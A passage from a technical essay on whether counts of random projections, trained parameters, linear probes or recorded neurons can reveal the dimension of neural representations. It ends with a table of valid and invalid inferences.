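Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, found the same effect in image classifiers. Training all the weights for a few steps before restricting training to random directions reduced the number of directions needed for high accuracy, and a stricter target increased it. They explain both results with the formula

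directions needed ≈ number of weights − (Gaussian width)²

The Gaussian width measures how large the region of good-enough weights looks from the starting point. To compute it, one projects the region onto a unit sphere around that point and averages half the projection's extent along random Gaussian vectors. Larsen and colleagues call the result the "threshold training dimension", a less misleading name.

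### Training with very few parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) pushed these numbers much lower. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. For each weight matrix, the method takes the two strongest input and output directions, forms fixed random combinations of them, and trains only the strength of each combination. Many matrices can share the same strengths. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on example solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million.

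Changing the training signal has such a large effect that it would be hard to argue that mathematical reasoning is 13-dimensional. Llama models also needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the necessary knowledge and only need to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar interpretation, in which training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed half the performance gap.

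Papers in this area still often describe their results in terms of dimension. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) applies Li and colleagues' method to networks that solve differential equations, and reports that ten random directions are enough to match full training, although training takes longer. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the effect of reinforcement learning "low-dimensional" because an add-on with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the original model can reproduce it. For a model with seven billion parameters, 0.3% is still 21 million parameters.

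The number of trained parameters doesn't limit how many activation dimensions change. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning replaces W with W + vP, where P is a fixed random matrix and v is the only trained number. The layer's output then shifts by vPx. As x varies over cloud A, these shifts span all 4,096 dimensions.

### How many features fit in a layer

Confusion also arises because the mathematics behind the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma appears in work on how many features (properties of a text, such as whether it is a question) a layer can store. A layer with d coordinates has room for only d perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. In both settings, the required number of coordinates grows with the logarithm of the number of objects, divided by the square of a tolerance. But researchers use random projections to measure activations,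 whereas in the storage argument, random directions are places where a network could put its features.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that nearly perpendicular directions may still not be good enough. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as equivalent. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum

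x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_F a_F

where F is the number of features, zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text, and aᵢ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·x is within ε of zᵢ. The difficulty is interference, because the probe also picks up zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) from every other active feature j.

Suppose there are a million features with strengths between −1 and 1, and at most ten are active in any text. If the directions are random and each feature's probe uses the feature's own direction, the formula in the paper gives these results:

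| Largest cosine between two directions | Coordinates that suffice | Worst-case interference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 1,530 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | about 24,500 | 0.5 |

Both counts allow a 5% chance that a random draw fails. With 1,530 coordinates, a million directions fit with no two close together, but interference could be twice as large as the strongest possible signal. This construction requires 16 times as many coordinates to read every feature to within 0.5. Interference is usually smaller than the worst case because positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

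Garg and colleagues prove that the gap between storing and reading extends beyond this construction. If at most s of F features are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from about s log(F/s) coordinates. Linear probes need at least about s² log(F/s)/log s coordinates, and about s² log F are enough. In both cases, the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, but far fewer features can be active at once if they are read linearly. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probes doesn't help much.

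These bounds concern the capacity of a whole layer and can't tell us how many dimensions one concept occupies, because they assume that each feature has a single direction. Even then, the feature's direction aᵢ and its probe bᵢ may be almost perpendicular. Garg and colleagues show that what matters is that each probe is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. (If all the vectors have length close to 1, and the probes are accurate, aᵢ and bᵢ must nearly coincide.)

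### Curves that level off

A plot of forecasting performance against the number of random projections often rises steeply and then levels off. A plot of the variance explained by successive principal components often has the same shape, and researchers commonly read a linear dimension from it. This resemblance makes it natural to read a dimension from the first plot too. The table compares the two plots for cloud B, which has equal variance in ten directions and none elsewhere, and cloud C, where the concept direction has half of the total variance.

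| Cloud and measure | 1 direction | 10 directions | 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, R squared from random projections | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| B, variance explained by principal components | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| C, R squared from random projections | 34% | 89% | 99% |
| C, variance explained by principal components | 50% | 50% | 51% |

In cloud B, the curves are identical. In cloud C, the forecast is nearly perfect with 100 random projections, while 100 principal components leave almost half the variance unexplained. A 90% threshold refers to the label's variation on one plot and the cloud's variation on the other, so reaching both at similar numbers of projections and components would be a coincidence unless the cloud resembles cloud B.

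### Manifold capacity

Some theories connect projection counts to geometry, which supports the dimensional reading better than a shared name or a similar plot does. The most developed is the theory of manifold capacity. A class manifold is the set of activation vectors for one class, such as all pictures of dogs. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, asked how many coordinates a linear classifier needs to separate two groups when each of P classes is assigned to one of them at random.

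If each class is a single point, the answer is P/2. If each class fills a flat space of D dimensions, the classifier has to ignore all movement within that space, which costs it D directions per class. For manifolds of limited size, the number of coordinates N therefore satisfies

P/2 ≤ N ≤ P(1/2 + D)

With 100 classes of ten dimensions each, N lies between 50 and 1,050, near the lower end if the classes are compact and near the upper end if they are large. The capacity, P/N, is the number of classes the layer can separate per coordinate.

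The theory assumes that the manifolds have random orientations, that each class is equally likely to fall in either group, and that N and P are very large. Chung and colleagues summarise each manifold by the radius and dimension of a ball that would be about equally hard to classify. They calculate these from anchor points, the points that determine where the best boundary lies.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use a version that is literally a projection count. Their critical number, N_crit, is the smallest number of random projections at which the class manifolds remain linearly separable in at least half of all draws. It follows the formula

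N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ_eff · (1 + 1/R_eff²))

where D_eff and R_eff are the effective dimension and radius of the manifolds, and Ψ_eff is a number between 0 and 1 called utility. Take two classes with an effective dimension of 10 and a utility of 1. If the radius is 1, N_crit is 10, but if the radius is one third, N_crit is 2. We can infer the effective dimension from the count only if we also know the radius and the utility.

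Experiments on image classifiers show why it helps to keep these quantities separate. Chou and colleagues found that networks with lower effective dimension and lower utility were worse at distinguishing new classes. A fall in dimension lowers N_crit and a fall in utility raises it, so N_crit could stay the same even if both fell.

Even a correct value of D_eff does not give the number of dimensions that encode a concept. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes D_eff as the degrees of freedom of the noise within a manifold, and the manifold's radius as a noise-to-signal ratio. For refusal, D_eff would describe how refused questions differ from one another in ways that make classification harder. D_eff also depends on sample size, since *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) predicts that the effective dimension of a point cloud grows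 with the logarithm of the number of points per class.

*The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) applies the method to language models and describes capacity as showing how many dimensions are enough for a classifier to read out the categories. This is accurate if "dimensions" means random projections, but a reader could easily take it to mean the dimensions that encode the categories. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, avoid this ambiguity by treating a small N_crit as a sign that the classes are robustly separable.

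### How many neurons to record

Neuroscientists face a similar question because they can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons involved in a behaviour. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, treat the recorded neurons as a random projection of the whole circuit. They wanted to explain why a few principal components usually account for most of the activity in a recording of hundreds of neurons.

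Their explanation is that the tasks are simple. When a monkey reaches in various directions, two parameters, the angle of the reach and the time since it began, specify the averaged behaviour. Neural activity changes smoothly with both, so only a limited number of clearly different patterns can occur. Gao and Ganguli measure this number with the neuronal task complexity, which is the range of the task parameters divided by the distance over which activity stays similar. If activity changes substantially about six times during a reach and about five times around the circle of angles, the complexity is roughly 6 × 5 = 30.

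The number of principal components needed can't exceed this complexity, however many neurons the researchers record. If the activity is also randomly oriented relative to individual neurons, a recording preserves its geometry with a fractional error of ε when the number of neurons is at least about

(K/ε) · log(task complexity)

where K is the number of task parameters, 2 in this example. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, give a fuller version of the theory and test it on recordings from reaching monkeys.

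This formula starts from K, which the experimenters already know because they designed the task. To work backwards from the number of neurons to K, one must also know the complexity and the error.

For single trials, where averaging can't remove noise, Gao and Ganguli study activity near a flat subspace of K dimensions. They find that M neurons and T trials are roughly enough if M and T both exceed K and

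(signal-to-noise ratio) · √(MT) > K

With K = 20 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, this requires 400 neurons for 100 trials but only 40 for 1,000. The number of neurons required can therefore change tenfold while the dimension stays at 20. The number of neurons must still exceed K, because fewer than K readings can't determine a position in K dimensions. This limits the dimension when the goal is to recover the whole position in the subspace, but not when it is to predict one label.

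The theory also implies that a narrow dataset can make activity look simpler than it would across a broader one. Perich notes that motor cortex activity looks higher-dimensional across a broad set of movements than in the simple reaching tasks common in the mid-2000s. Similarly, if every prompt in a dataset comes from one template with two blanks, the activation cloud may be simple because the prompts vary so little.

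### Manifold learning from random projections

Hegde, Wakin and Baraniuk (2007), in *Random projections for manifold learning*, come closest to using random projections to measure intrinsic dimension. They project the data onto a modest number of random directions, estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between the projected points, and use those distances to reconstruct the shape of the manifold. In practice nobody knows in advance how many projections are needed, so they also give a procedure that adds projections until the reconstruction is good enough.

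The approach assumes that the data lie on a smooth manifold, that there are enough samples to reveal its shape, and that the projections approximately preserve distances. Baraniuk and Wakin's bound gives a number of projections sufficient for the last assumption to hold. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) points out that random directions have a disadvantage, because m principal components exactly preserve the geometry of a flat m-dimensional subspace.

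Here the estimate of intrinsic dimension comes from the distances between points, and the number of projections only has to be large enough to preserve those distances. For example, if TwoNN estimates a dimension of 12 from 200 random projections of an activation cloud and still estimates 12 from 400, the agreement suggests that 200 projections were enough.

### When a count limits a dimension

A set of k projections can put an upper limit on a dimension if it loses no relevant information. If the k readings contain all the information the activations contain about a label, the label's sufficient linear dimension is at most k, by definition. If a linear predictor can reconstruct every activation coordinate exactly from the k readings, the activations lie in a flat space of at most k dimensions, so their intrinsic dimension is also at most k.

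A forecast that reaches 90% of full performance meets neither condition, because the missing 10% may depend on many other directions. Suppose the label in cloud C is the concept coordinate plus a small term that depends on the sum of the squares of 1,000 other coordinates. If the small term accounts for 5% of the label's variance, about 20 random projections give an R squared of 90%. But the sufficient linear dimension is 1,001, because all 1,001 coordinates affect the label.

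The table applies these results to the inferences researchers are most likely to make. Unless otherwise noted, the count is for a linear predictor of one label with a target such as 90%.

| Inference | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small count, so low concept dimension | Invalid | The forecast can reach its target without most of the concept's directions. In the example above, the count is about 20 and the sufficient linear dimension is 1,001. |
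| k projections keep everything the activations reveal about a label, so its sufficient linear dimension is at most k | Valid | This follows from the definition, but the limit may be far too high. |
| Large count, so high concept dimension | Invalid | In cloud A, the count is about 3,690 for a concept with one direction. |
| Low intrinsic dimension, so small count | Valid under stated conditions | The cloud must be nearly flat and almost free of noise. On a curved cloud, a small count may require a nonlinear predictor and extremely precise readings. |
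| Small count, so low intrinsic dimension | Valid under stated conditions | The projections must allow a linear predictor to reconstruct every coordinate, not just one label. In cloud C, 11 projections predict the concept, but the intrinsic dimension is 4,096. |
| Same count for every label, so the count is a property of the cloud | Valid under stated conditions | The labels must include some that depend on low-variance directions, and a probe on the full activations must be able to predict them all. The property is how the cloud's variance is spread, which may differ greatly from its intrinsic dimension. |
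| Few trained parameters, so low concept dimension or low intrinsic dimension | Invalid | The number of parameters depends on the starting weights and the training method, and even one parameter can change activations in every dimension. |
| Small N_crit, so low effective dimension within classes | Valid under stated conditions | The radius and utility of the class manifolds must be known. |
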